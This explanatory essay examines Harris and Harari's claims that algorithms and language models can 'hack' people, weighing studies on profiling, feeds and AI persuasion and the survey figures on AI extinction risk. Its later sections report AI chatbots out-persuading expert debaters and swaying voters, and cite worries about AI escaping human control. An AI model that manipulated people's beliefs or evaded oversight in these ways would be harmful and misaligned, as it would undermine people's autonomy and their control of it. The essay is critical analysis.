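# Tristan Harris and Yuval Noah Harari on technology, AI and human agency

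## Who Harris and Harari are and what they have done together

Tristan Harris is an American technology critic who used to work at Google as a design ethicist. Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian whose books have sold in the tens of millions. Since 2018 they have argued together, in two long conversations and one newspaper essay, that computers can learn enough about people to steer their choices. They also argue that democracies and markets, which depend on those choices, have no good defense yet. Harari uses the phrase "hacking a human being" to mean understanding a person's body and mind well enough to predict, and then manipulate, what the person does.

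Harris and Harari began by discussing recommender systems in 2018 and had turned to large language models by 2023. A recommender system chooses which posts or videos a user sees next. Platforms train it on records of what people clicked, watched and skipped, so that it gets better at picking what will keep each person clicking and watching, which the industry calls engagement. A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. With further training it can write, answer questions and hold a conversation.

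### Two careers

Harris came to the subject through persuasion. On his own website Tristan Harris traces his interest in influence from a childhood as a magician, through coursework in Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab, to his job at Google. In 2013, while he worked there, he circulated a slide deck asking colleagues to distract users less, and he went on to become the company's design ethicist, whose job was to ask how its products ought to treat people's attention. He then left to run Time Well Spent, a non-profit campaign. The World Economic Forum's *Tristan Harris*, a speaker's biography, gives its aim as changing the "race for attention" by showing how technology "hijacks minds". ("Hijack" was Harris's word. "Hack" came from Harari.)

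Harris blamed incentives more than bad designers. Companies that depend on attention compete for it, so a designer who makes an app less gripping loses users to one who doesn't, however decent both are. In 2018 Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that took over the campaign and widened it. One of his co-founders was Aza Raskin, the designer who devised infinite scroll, which keeps a page from ever ending. Harris and Raskin also host the center's podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*. Their work has since moved toward AI. The Milken Institute's *Tristan Harris*, a 2026 biography, presents him as a leading voice on the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

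Harari earned a doctorate at Oxford, teaches history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and is a research fellow at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Commonwealth Club's event page *Yuval Noah Harari and Aza Raskin* lists his sales as 45 million books in 65 languages. *Sapiens*, which made his name, argues that humans came to dominate the planet because large numbers of strangers can cooperate around shared stories such as gods, money and nations. *Homo Deus* asks what will happen to people once algorithms understand them better than they understand themselves. *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018) applies the same concern to current politics and work. *Nexus* (2024) is a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI, including the canonization of the Bible and the early modern witch-hunts. It rejects the idea that more information naturally leads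 to more truth.

### How they met

Harris and Harari met in 2016 on a trip to Chile and Antarctica. The trip was most likely part of the fifth Congreso del Futuro, a week of public science talks that the Chilean Senate held that January. The Weizmann Institute's *Congress of the Future* (2016), an account by two scientists who took part, describes dozens of participants flying on to southern Chile and Antarctica. The Congreso del Futuro's *Programa 2016* (2016) lists Harari for a talk called "Data Religion" and a panel on whether artificial intelligence would overtake biological intelligence. It does not list Harris as a speaker.

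The panel gives a fair idea of Harari's concerns at the time. According to the Senado de Chile's *Informe Final Congreso del Futuro 2016* (2016), he told the audience that intelligence was separating from consciousness, and that the great political and economic question would be what to do with people machines had made useless. The Senate's summary, which is only a paragraph long, does not mention phones or feeds.

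Harari took from Harris concrete examples of how products affect their users, of the kind a person learns by being in the room when designers choose a notification or a default setting. Harris took from Harari the question of where a society places authority. Over the centuries, people have given scripture, kings, voters and customers the final say on how to live and whom to obey. If that authority is now shifting to algorithms, then Harris's complaint that gripping apps waste people's time is also about who governs them.

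### The joint record

*Wired* published their first conversation on 4 October 2018 as an article, a video and a podcast episode. Nicholas Thompson, then the magazine's editor in chief, interviewed the pair on camera. The show notes, WIRED's *Hacking Humans*, link the conversation to Harari's new book, *21 Lessons*, and open with a viewer who sits down to watch one video and loses an hour to the ones that follow. The conversation also drew notice outside the technology press. Two weeks later Toda, a peace institute, recommended it to readers in *How Humans Get Hacked* (2018), which highlighted the image of an internet user playing chess against a supercomputer that wins every time.

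The second conversation is a podcast of about two hours, which the Center for Humane Technology released on 15 January 2021 as a special episode of *Your Undivided Attention*, hosted by Harris. The center's page for it, *Two Million Years in Two Hours* (2021), describes a history of how technology and democracy developed together, from Paleolithic tribes to city states, kingdoms and nation states. Harari also complained in the episode that conversations like this one get stuck in dystopia and never reach the equally hard questions that would follow if people managed to avoid it.

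After ChatGPT's release, Harari, Harris and Raskin wrote an essay for *The New York Times* whose title begins "You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill". It ran on 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable language model. The essay's central claim, as Mollman (2023) reported the same day in *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'*, was that AI had mastered language and could therefore manipulate the "operating system of civilization".

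Harris and Harari seem to have released nothing else together as of December 2026. Of the three works, only the essay is strictly joint, since all its authors signed the whole text. In the conversations, a claim belongs to whoever made it, though Harris and Harari each leave much of what the other says unchallenged.

Several later items could be mistaken for joint work by Harris and Harari. On 3 October 2024 Harari discussed *Nexus* at the Commonwealth Club in California with Raskin, not Harris. The Bloomberg reporter Shirin Ghaffary moderated, and the Center for Humane Technology co-presented the event and released it on its podcast. The episode page, the Center for Humane Technology's *'A Turning Point in History'* (2024), also notes that Harari and Raskin both signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in AI development. Many other people also signed it. On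 stage, Harari called the letter "a PR trick" and said that nobody had really expected everybody to stop.

In January 2026 Harari had his own session at Davos, which Irene Tracey moderated. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) summarizes the session, where he argued that AI is unlike any earlier tool because it is an agent that can learn and decide for itself.

Both men appear in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell that opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. The film features more than 40 people, including the heads of several AI companies. Book and Film Globe's *'The A.I. Doc' Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI* quotes one line from each man. Harris fears for people's lives, saying he knows people working in AI who don't expect their children to reach high school. Harari, discussing deepfakes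 and surveillance, fears for democracy: "If you lose all trust, democracy is simply impossible." Two quotations in a review prove little about how the men's views differ, but the difference in subject fits their careers.

### A critic whom Silicon Valley liked

In 2018 the tech industry embraced Harari even as he attacked it. Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls* called him a "darling of Silicon Valley" and counted Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg among the admirers of *Sapiens*, while noting that he openly criticized Facebook and other firms for exploiting personal data. That November *The New York Times* profiled him under the headline "Tech C.E.O.s Are in Love With Their Principal Doomsayer". Harris told the paper he was puzzled that the companies kept inviting Harari to their campuses, since what he said there undermined the advertising and engagement model that paid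 for the campuses. Battelle had recommended *Homo Deus* to the whole industry, but eighteen months later, in *When Tech Loves Its Fiercest Critics, Buyer Beware* (2018), he called Harari "tech's favorite self-flagellant".

Ghaffary asked Harari much the same question in 2024. In the transcript, the Center for Humane Technology's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2024), he replies that most of the executives he meets are worried themselves. After an hour or two of talk, he says, they agree that slowing down would be a good idea but say they can't because their competitors won't. On this account, they like Harari because he publicly expresses what they privately think.

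That is probably true of some of them, but it is a generous reading, and there are less flattering explanations. A company can accept a warning about the fate of the species while changing very little this quarter. And when a historian says that algorithms can know people better than they know themselves, he is also telling advertisers that the product works, whether or not he intends to.

The welcome did not amount to agreement. In April 2019 Harari debated Zuckerberg, who gave a largely positive account of social media and its algorithms. Harari replied that the platforms were fragmenting society, concentrating wealth in a small elite and eroding independent thought. Tech Brew (2019) reported both that debate and another from the same week, in which the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li told Harari that she envied philosophers, who don't have to build the solutions. Her criticism was fair, and critics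 could make a similar one of most of what Harris and Harari propose.

### Wilson's three speeds

In the 2021 podcast, Harris and Harari share a frame from the biologist E. O. Wilson, who said in 2009 that humanity's real problem was its combination of Stone Age emotions, medieval institutions and godlike technology. The point is that the three change at different speeds. Fear, anger and the wish for approval evolved in small bands of foragers and have barely changed in recorded history. Courts, parliaments and schools take decades to change. Technology can change within months, as when GPT-4 was released less than four months after ChatGPT. So products act directly on people's emotions, which change the slowest, and the institutions that might protect people respond late.

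Harris had spent his career on how products affect emotions, and Harari on how institutions rise and fail. In the 2023 essay, they kept Wilson's vocabulary when they wrote of "godlike powers", but they asked for time to upgrade "19th-century institutions", where Wilson had said medieval ones. The exact century matters little to the argument, which depends on institutions lagging behind technology.

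Speaking separately, Harris and Harari have drawn on rather different precedents for the harder question of how a society closes the lag. At the Commonwealth Club, Harari chose the Industrial Revolution. He said life was far better in 2000 than in 1800 by almost every measure except the health of the planet, but nobody in 1800 knew how to build an industrial society, and people learned by trying things. Even Belgium built an empire in the Congo once it industrialized, because people then believed that an industrial society had to control its raw materials and markets. Others concluded that only a totalitarian state could handle industrial machinery. Harari gave humanity a C-minus for how it managed industrialization and doubted that the same grade would be good enough with AI.

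Harris tells a more hopeful story than Harari, whose example is of institutions that learned only after the disaster. In the Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, recorded for the film's release, Harris recalled *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war that more than 100 million Americans watched in one night. Ronald Reagan also saw it and was left depressed, and four years later he signed an agreement with the Soviet Union to start cutting nuclear arsenals. Harris granted that the drama was not enough on its own. Still, he thinks that a public that sees a danger clearly, and knows that everyone else sees it, can push institutions to act before the disaster.

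Wilson's line is hard to dispute as a description of unequal speeds, but it explains little. People had the same Stone Age emotions, and institutions that were already old, when the printing press, radio and television arrived. Democracy survived some of those changes and grew out of others. To show that this time is different, Harris and Harari need the further claim that computers can "hack" people in a way a printing press could not.

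## What they mean by hacking a human being

In the 2018 conversation, transcribed in *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself* (Thompson, 2018), Nicholas Thompson asked Harari what computers could do to people that religion and books could not do a century ago. Harari replied that it was possible to hack people to some extent even then, but not nearly as well. He added that whoever understands people well enough to predict them can usually also manipulate, control and even replace them.

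Harari said that algorithms will never understand anybody perfectly and don't have to: "you just need to be better than the average human being." He had just said that the real key was whether somebody could understand you better than you understand yourself, so the comparison is with your own self-knowledge, not with how well the average friend reads you. That is a harder standard, since a computer could read you better than a friend does and still understand you less well than you understand yourself. When Thompson asked whether we were there yet, Harari guessed that if not, we were approaching very fast.

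The argument has three steps:

1. Data can reveal things about people that they do not know about themselves.
2. Whoever can predict a person can usually steer that person.
3. Companies and governments have the means and the motive to do it.

A motive for hacking people is easy to find. Harris compared Facebook to a priest who hears two billion confessions and makes his living by selling access to the booth. In the video of the conversation, he said that some governments use thousands of automated browsers to play one video and then another, so that YouTube will recommend the same pairing to real viewers. Whether anyone is able to hack people depends on the claims about self-knowledge and steering.

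Harris reached the same conclusion from a different starting point. As a child magician, he had learned that some tricks work on everybody, whatever their education or language. He used magic to explain hacking in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee (available on openparliament.ca), saying that the magician knows something about the limits of your mind that you don't. Since a magician doesn't need to know anything about you in particular, Harris's argument can rest on knowledge of people in general, while Harari's requires close knowledge of one person. The two men did not dwell on this difference in 2018. The evidence supports Harris's version better.

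### A can of Coke and a game of chess

Harari's main example comes from his own life. He realized he was gay at 21, and has wondered ever since how he could have missed it for five or six years. He thinks an algorithm could have told him at 14 by tracking his eyes when a man and a woman in swimsuits appeared on *Baywatch*. If Coca-Cola had worked this out and Pepsi hadn't, Coca-Cola would have shown him a commercial with a shirtless man, while Pepsi would have used one with a girl in a bikini. The next morning he would have bought a Coke and thought he had chosen it freely.

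The example explains well how someone's behavior might reveal something he hasn't noticed about himself. But Harari assumes that an advertiser could use this to sell him a drink, saying only that "naturally enough" he buys the Coke. A teenager can enjoy looking at the man in the commercial and still prefer Pepsi.

Harris's example was YouTube. You come back from lunch meaning to watch one video a friend sent you, and "wake up from a trance" three hours later. Google has records of what got two billion people to click on another video, and Harris likened its software to a chess program that has played a billion games against minds like yours. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost to IBM's Deep Blue because the computer could calculate more moves ahead, and an ordinary viewer has even less chance against YouTube. Harris said the computer will win "a lot more often than not".

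Thompson objected that chess has a winner and a loser, whereas YouTube might recommend this conversation to someone who would be glad to see it. Harris replied that it depends on YouTube's goal. If YouTube asked you to meditate for two hours and say what you really wanted, then used its data to find you the perfect ukulele lesson, that could be great. But he said the system picks whatever will keep you on the screen, so a teenage girl watching a video about dieting gets one about anorexia.

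This is a good reply, though it changes what the metaphor is about. The viewer loses when what holds her attention differs from what she would want on reflection. When the two coincide, as with the ukulele, better prediction helps her. The chess comparison therefore doesn't show how often people lose, and finding out would require measuring how often the two differ.

Harris's second example was a factual news video about 9/11 that led straight to the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020) partly supports him. By then, YouTube was no longer more likely overall to recommend a conspiracy video than the viewer's previous choices would suggest. But after someone clicked on one, the chance that YouTube would recommend another was still high, though falling.

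### Do computers know people better than they know themselves?

In a narrow sense, software can plainly know a person better than they know themselves. Harris described software that measures a person's heart rate with an ordinary camera by detecting tiny pulses of blood in the face. Few people could state their own pulse as accurately. Harari's claim requires much more than this, because it is about desires, fears and choices.

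The best-known evidence at the time was *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). The study recruited 86,220 Facebook users who had completed a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, the ones psychologists most often use: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A computer model predicted each person's scores from the pages they had Liked, and friends or relatives of some users filled in a 10-item version about them. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the users' own scores, compared with 0.49 for the ratings by friends and relatives, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the model needed 10 Likes to judge personality more accurately than a colleague, 70 for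 a friend or roommate, 150 for a relative and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

This result is impressive, but it can't establish Harari's claim, because the study treated users' own descriptions of themselves as the correct answers. By that measure, each user would score a perfect 1, and the computer scored 0.56. The study can show that a computer is better than your spouse at guessing what you would say about yourself, but not that it knows you better than you do.

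One of the findings does come closer. When Youyou and colleagues predicted life outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health, the model's scores did better on some of them than the users' own personality scores. So Likes contain information that a personality questionnaire misses. Still, the computer beat a questionnaire there, and the person could have answered a direct question. Someone who smokes usually knows it. Nor do people describe themselves in an especially flattering way: *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, which pooled 152 samples and 33,033 people, found that average self-ratings generally matched the ratings that others gave. (Averages can hide plenty of individual self-deception, of course.)

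Later work has made such profiling much easier but has not settled the question. For *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz gave Facebook posts to two of OpenAI's language models. The models' ratings correlated with users' self-ratings at 0.29 to 0.33, according to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026). Peters and Matz found this about as accurate as human observers, though only 68 users had friends' ratings for comparison.

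Wright and colleagues did better in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026). They collected video diaries or spoken streams of thought from more than 160 people, then had models such as ChatGPT and Claude answer a personality questionnaire as each speaker would. The models' answers matched the speakers' self-ratings at least as closely as ratings by friends and family typically do in other studies. The models' scores also predicted people's daily emotions, stress and mental health diagnoses. But the study again used self-ratings as the standard for accuracy. As of 2026, researchers didn't know whether AI could outperform self-reports at predicting how someone's relationships, health or career will turn out, according to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*. Doing so would come close to Harari's threshold.

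A personality score is also much easier to predict than what a particular person will do next. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to predicting what a person will do. They built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions, which had taken almost two and a half hours to complete. They then put the people and their twins through 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. The correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' averaged only 0.20.

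The twins scored 0.748 on a measure of how closely each matched its human, where 1 is a perfect match. A model given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and political party, scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. Most of the twins' advantage over random answers could therefore be achieved with demographics alone. Harris told Thompson, without giving a baseline, that click patterns alone reveal someone's Big Five traits "with 80 percent accuracy", but that figure means little unless we know how accurate guessing would be.

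Another team reported better twins after interviewing more than 1,000 people for two hours each. Its twins predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers later. Peng and colleagues reply that the interviews may have overlapped with the test questions. Platforms also hold years of behavior that no questionnaire collects, and models keep improving, so 0.20 is unlikely to be the limit. Still, 0.20 is far below what "better than you know yourself" would require.

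The evidence supports Harari's own example better than his general claim. *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports that Kosinski and colleagues studied over 58,000 Facebook users and could infer sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes from their Likes in more than 80 percent of cases, while the correlations for personality ran from 0.29 to 0.43. An advertiser might well have guessed the young Harari's sexuality correctly. But the researchers could check their guesses only against users who had stated their orientation, and the young Harari could not have stated his.

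### Does prediction give control?

Harari's claim that prediction "usually" brings control needs its own evidence, because people can often predict behavior they can't change. A parent, for example, can confidently predict that a toddler will refuse to go to bed and still be unable to do anything about it. Experiments on feeds and recommendations provide some evidence for Harari's claim.

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that imitated YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from recommendations. Some people got a balanced menu, with two videos from each side. Others got a slanted one, with three videos that agreed with the one they had just watched and one that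 opposed it. The slanted menu raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. In one experiment, it also led moderates who began with a liberal video to watch for 7.3 minutes longer (the average session was 23 minutes). In another, it led moderates who began with a conservative video to leave 4.9 minutes sooner.

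Opinions hardly moved, and the few detectable effects were 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the "rabbit hole" theory by assigning people to sequences of increasingly extreme videos, and again found only minimal shifts. They add that a single session can't rule out effects over years, effects on a small number of vulnerable people, or effects of YouTube's algorithm before the company changed it in 2019. The last caveat matters because Harris was speaking in 2018.

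Academics working with Meta had found something similar on real platforms. During the 2020 American election, they switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. According to the results, published in 2023, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different political content, but their attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. For a while this looked like strong evidence against Harris.

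Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, give a reason to doubt that reading. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, just as at Meta, but turning it on did. Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, positively.

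The asymmetry arose because the algorithm promoted conservative posts, which led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was switched off. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off therefore can't detect this effect. The effects were modest (about an eighth of a standard deviation on a combined index of political opinions), and neither party loyalty nor hostility toward the other party changed. The University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues shift more quickly than political identities, which may take much longer than seven weeks to change.

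Changes to a feed can also shift partisan hostility if they target it. In an experiment run on X in 2024 and published in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days. Moving the posts shifted users' feelings toward the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain cautioned that the experiment took place during the most heated phase of the 2024 election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics, so the size of the effect may not carry over to calmer times.

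Both experiments on X support Harris's view that whoever controls the feed can change some opinions without users noticing. They give much less support to Harari's explanation, that a computer can understand users better than they understand themselves. Gauthier and colleagues found that the feed pushed opinion in one direction, as a newspaper owner might by putting conservative stories on the front page, and Piccardi's team applied the same rule to everybody. Neither result requires the computer to have that understanding, though personal data may well help keep people scrolling long enough for the feed to influence them.

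The evidence on whether the viewer "loses" is thinner. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching to X's algorithmic feed for seven weeks raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but did not significantly change life satisfaction. The average user was apparently no better or worse off, which fits poorly with Harris's chess analogy, but this is weak evidence about the teenager he was worried about.

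### The 70 percent figure and Cambridge Analytica

Harris told Thompson that recommendations drive 70 percent of what people watch on YouTube, and concluded that viewing is not really a choice. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, gave that figure at a trade show in January 2018, and it spread through headlines such as one cited in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022). Outsiders can't check it without the company's data. Hosseinmardi and colleagues, as summarized by Liu and colleagues, tracked people's browsing across the web and found that views often began with links on other sites.

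Even if the figure is right, Harris's conclusion does not follow from it. A person who picks one video from a recommended list has still picked it. In Liu's experiments, partisans chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than random selection would produce, whichever menu they saw. Another of Harris's sums went wrong in a similar way. He reasoned that if one in a thousand people believed Alex Jones, whose videos had two billion views, that would make two million new conspiracy theorists. But two billion views are not two billion viewers. ("Mathematics is not our strong suit," Harari remarked.)

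The Cambridge Analytica claim is weaker still. The British consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a researcher's personality quiz, and it told clients that it could fit political messages to each voter's Big Five traits. Harris said the affair was about "the hacking of Brexit" and of American elections. In 2020 Britain's Information Commissioner reported that the firm had no involvement in the Brexit referendum beyond some early inquiries, and that its methods were mostly standard ones. There is no good evidence that its profiles swung votes in America either. Facebook Likes are also a weak guide to personality. A correlation of 0.40 between Likes and a trait, near the top of what Kosinski and colleagues found, accounts for only 16 percent of the variation between people.

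Microtargeting, which means using data to fit a message to an individual or a small group, can still work. Liu and colleagues cite work by Tappin and colleagues in which targeted videos averaging 52 seconds had significant effects on attitudes to immigration and welfare. But these experimental results don't show that Cambridge Analytica used the technique well, and the firm had a strong incentive to exaggerate.

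### Critics who believe the sales pitch

The writer Cory Doctorow made this his central complaint in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). Technology companies tell advertisers that they can change what people do, and critics who would never trust those companies on privacy or tax believe this claim. Doctorow observes that people have long claimed to have invented mind control, and that they have been fooling themselves or others. He thinks that much of what is called persuasion is only finding people who already want something, and that the companies' real power comes from monopoly. A search engine with no serious rival can shape what people believe without understanding their minds, because it is where they go for answers.

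In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, called this habit "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts the industry's inflated claims and presents them as dangers. He thinks it does practical harm by distracting from the duller problems that existing technology already causes.

The 70 percent figure and Cambridge Analytica's profiles are both examples of what Doctorow and Vinsel describe. Each began as a company's claim about its own power, and Harris repeated it as a warning. The best reply is that the case no longer depends on what companies say. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's cooperation and found that its algorithm changed opinions. On a platform with a very large audience, a shift of a few points could matter in a close election even if no individual has been "hacked" in Harari's sense. But this is a more modest claim than the one Harari made in 2018. It is also compatible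 with Doctorow's, since a feed matters most when people have few alternatives.

Darshana Narayanan, a neuroscientist, attacked Harari's science in a 2022 essay for *Current Affairs*, "The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari". She accused him of sacrificing science to sensationalism, making serious factual errors and presenting speculation as certain. She argued that his predictions about the human future rely on an outdated view that greatly overstates how much genes determine.

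Her criticism bears on hacking because Harari gave biology such a large part in it. In 2018 he said that "in order to hack human beings, you need biology", and that some of the most important tools were coming from brain science. The best defense of Harari is that prediction doesn't require biology. The model that beat people's friends in 2015 used Facebook Likes, and a recommender system learns from clicks. Neither uses a theory of the brain or the genome, so both would work as well if every biological claim in Harari's books were wrong. Prediction is therefore possible even if Narayanan is right, but without the biology Harari loses his main reason for thinking that machines were about to detect much more than behavior.

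## The 2023 claim that AI can hack language

The argument in the 2023 essay doesn't depend on biology or a profile of the user. In 2018 Harris and Harari worried about software that selects what people see. A recommender system can only offer what somebody has already made, so YouTube can't show you a video that would change your mind about immigration if no such video exists. A large language model can write the argument on the spot, read your objection and answer it. It can do this for anyone who types to it, even without a record of what they have clicked on.

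### From language to control

In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) call language the operating system of culture because myths, laws, money, friendships and computer code all emerge from it. They say that AI has mastered language, meaning that it can generate and manipulate words, sounds and images.

Their next premise is that AI will know how to exploit the weaknesses, biases and addictions of the human mind, and will form intimate relationships with people. People get most of their beliefs about the world from journalists, friends, art and religion, so an AI that produced much of this material could change those beliefs without force. In *The Matrix*, machines had to plug into human brains to control society. Harari and colleagues think telling people the right story would be enough, and that AI could get people to do any shooting that was necessary.

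Their precedent is social media, which they call the "first contact" between AI and humanity. They say humanity lost, because very primitive software that only chose among posts people had written was enough to polarize societies, damage mental health and unravel democracy. They call large language models the second contact. "Lost" is too strong given the modest effects researchers have measured in experiments on feeds. But the comparison holds up well in one respect, because platforms did put this software in front of billions of people years before anybody could measure its effects.

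The argument's weakest step is from producing language to controlling the things made from it. A chatbot can draft a law in seconds, but a legislature still has to pass it, and a new holy book still needs believers. Societies have rules about whose words count, so AI gets the "master key" only if it can persuade the people who hold authority, or if they hand their authority over. At Davos in January 2026, Harari broadened the claim without resolving this problem, saying that AI would take over anything made of words, including law, books and religion.

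### The airplane

Harari and colleagues open the essay with a different danger. They ask readers to imagine that half the engineers who built an airplane say it has a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. They then cite a 2022 survey of "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". They write that half of those surveyed put the chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future AI at 10 percent or more.

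The survey is the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group. AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 people who had published at either of two major machine learning conferences in 2021, and 738 of them (17 percent) answered at least part of the survey. Only random subsets of these people were asked the two questions about extinction. One asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 percent. The other asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10 percent. The essay's "half" comes from this second median, which means that at least half of the answers were 10 percent or higher.

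Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, checked the claim in 2023 and found that only 81 people had given a figure of 10 percent or higher. Nirit Weiss-Blatt repeated Mitchell's count in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. Weiss-Blatt reported that 149 people had answered the first question and 162 the second. She called the "half of over 700" claim false and asked *The New York Times* for a correction.

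Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She explains that people did not skip the extinction questions; the survey assigned each version at random. This answers Mitchell's point well, because a random 162 people can give a fair estimate of what all 738 would have said. The 83 percent who never replied are a bigger worry. However, Grace reports that in the 2023 survey, the median answer among respondents who had given the subject little thought was 5 percent, the same as everyone else's. If alarmed researchers had been more likely to reply and had raised the result, the people who had barely considered the question should have given lower numbers.

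The figures are rough. The median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and so can't be more likely. AI Impacts suggests that this could be chance, since different people answered each question, or that a more specific story feels more probable.

The next survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), was much larger, with 2,778 respondents. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave extinction a probability of at least 10 percent, depending on which question they were asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the general question drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The "half" figure was therefore at the top of the range, but not an outlier.

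The statistic has held up better than the airplane analogy. The survey sampled conference authors, some of them students, and most had not built the AI systems in question. Its questions set no deadline, while the analogy concerns a single flight. They also counted disempowerment, which could leave everyone alive. A closer match came in September 2026, when the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10 percent and said that his company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has estimated 10 to 20 percent. Both men know the technology, but their estimates are still guesses.

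The airplane comparison also has little to do with language. You could think that AI will probably never escape human control and still fear its effect on elections, or the reverse.

### How well AI persuades

Harari and colleagues asked what would happen when computers became as good at politics as they are at chess. Computers now seem to be better than anyone at one kind of political argument, text chat between strangers.

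*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and several groups of people could change opinions. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a person who was trying to change their mind, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The debaters remained less persuasive than the AI even after being coached with the model that had beaten them. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters in the main comparison had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

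But the AI's advantage over other persuaders doesn't mean that listeners are helpless. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to something too small to detect. This is a long way from a "curtain of illusions" that nobody can tear down. However, the experiments measured the effect of very little conversation, and many people now talk to a chatbot every day. Nobody knows whether the effects would accumulate.

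In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether AI can change behavior as well as opinions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, they had AI models ask participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Most of this effect was among people who already supported the cause. Signing a petition also takes little effort, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI could make anyone "pull the trigger".

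Votes are harder to move than opinions about policy. Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points toward him on a 100-point scale, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points toward Harris. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. Support shifted by about 10 points when the team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections.

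Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that about a third of the American effect remained after a month, and that political advertising typically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. That comparison makes the chatbots look somewhat more persuasive than they are, because feeling a few points warmer toward a candidate is much easier than switching your vote.

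### Facts or personal data?

The experiments mostly suggest that AI's persuasiveness does not come from knowing people intimately. If it did, the 2023 worry would be the same as the 2018 one, only with better software.

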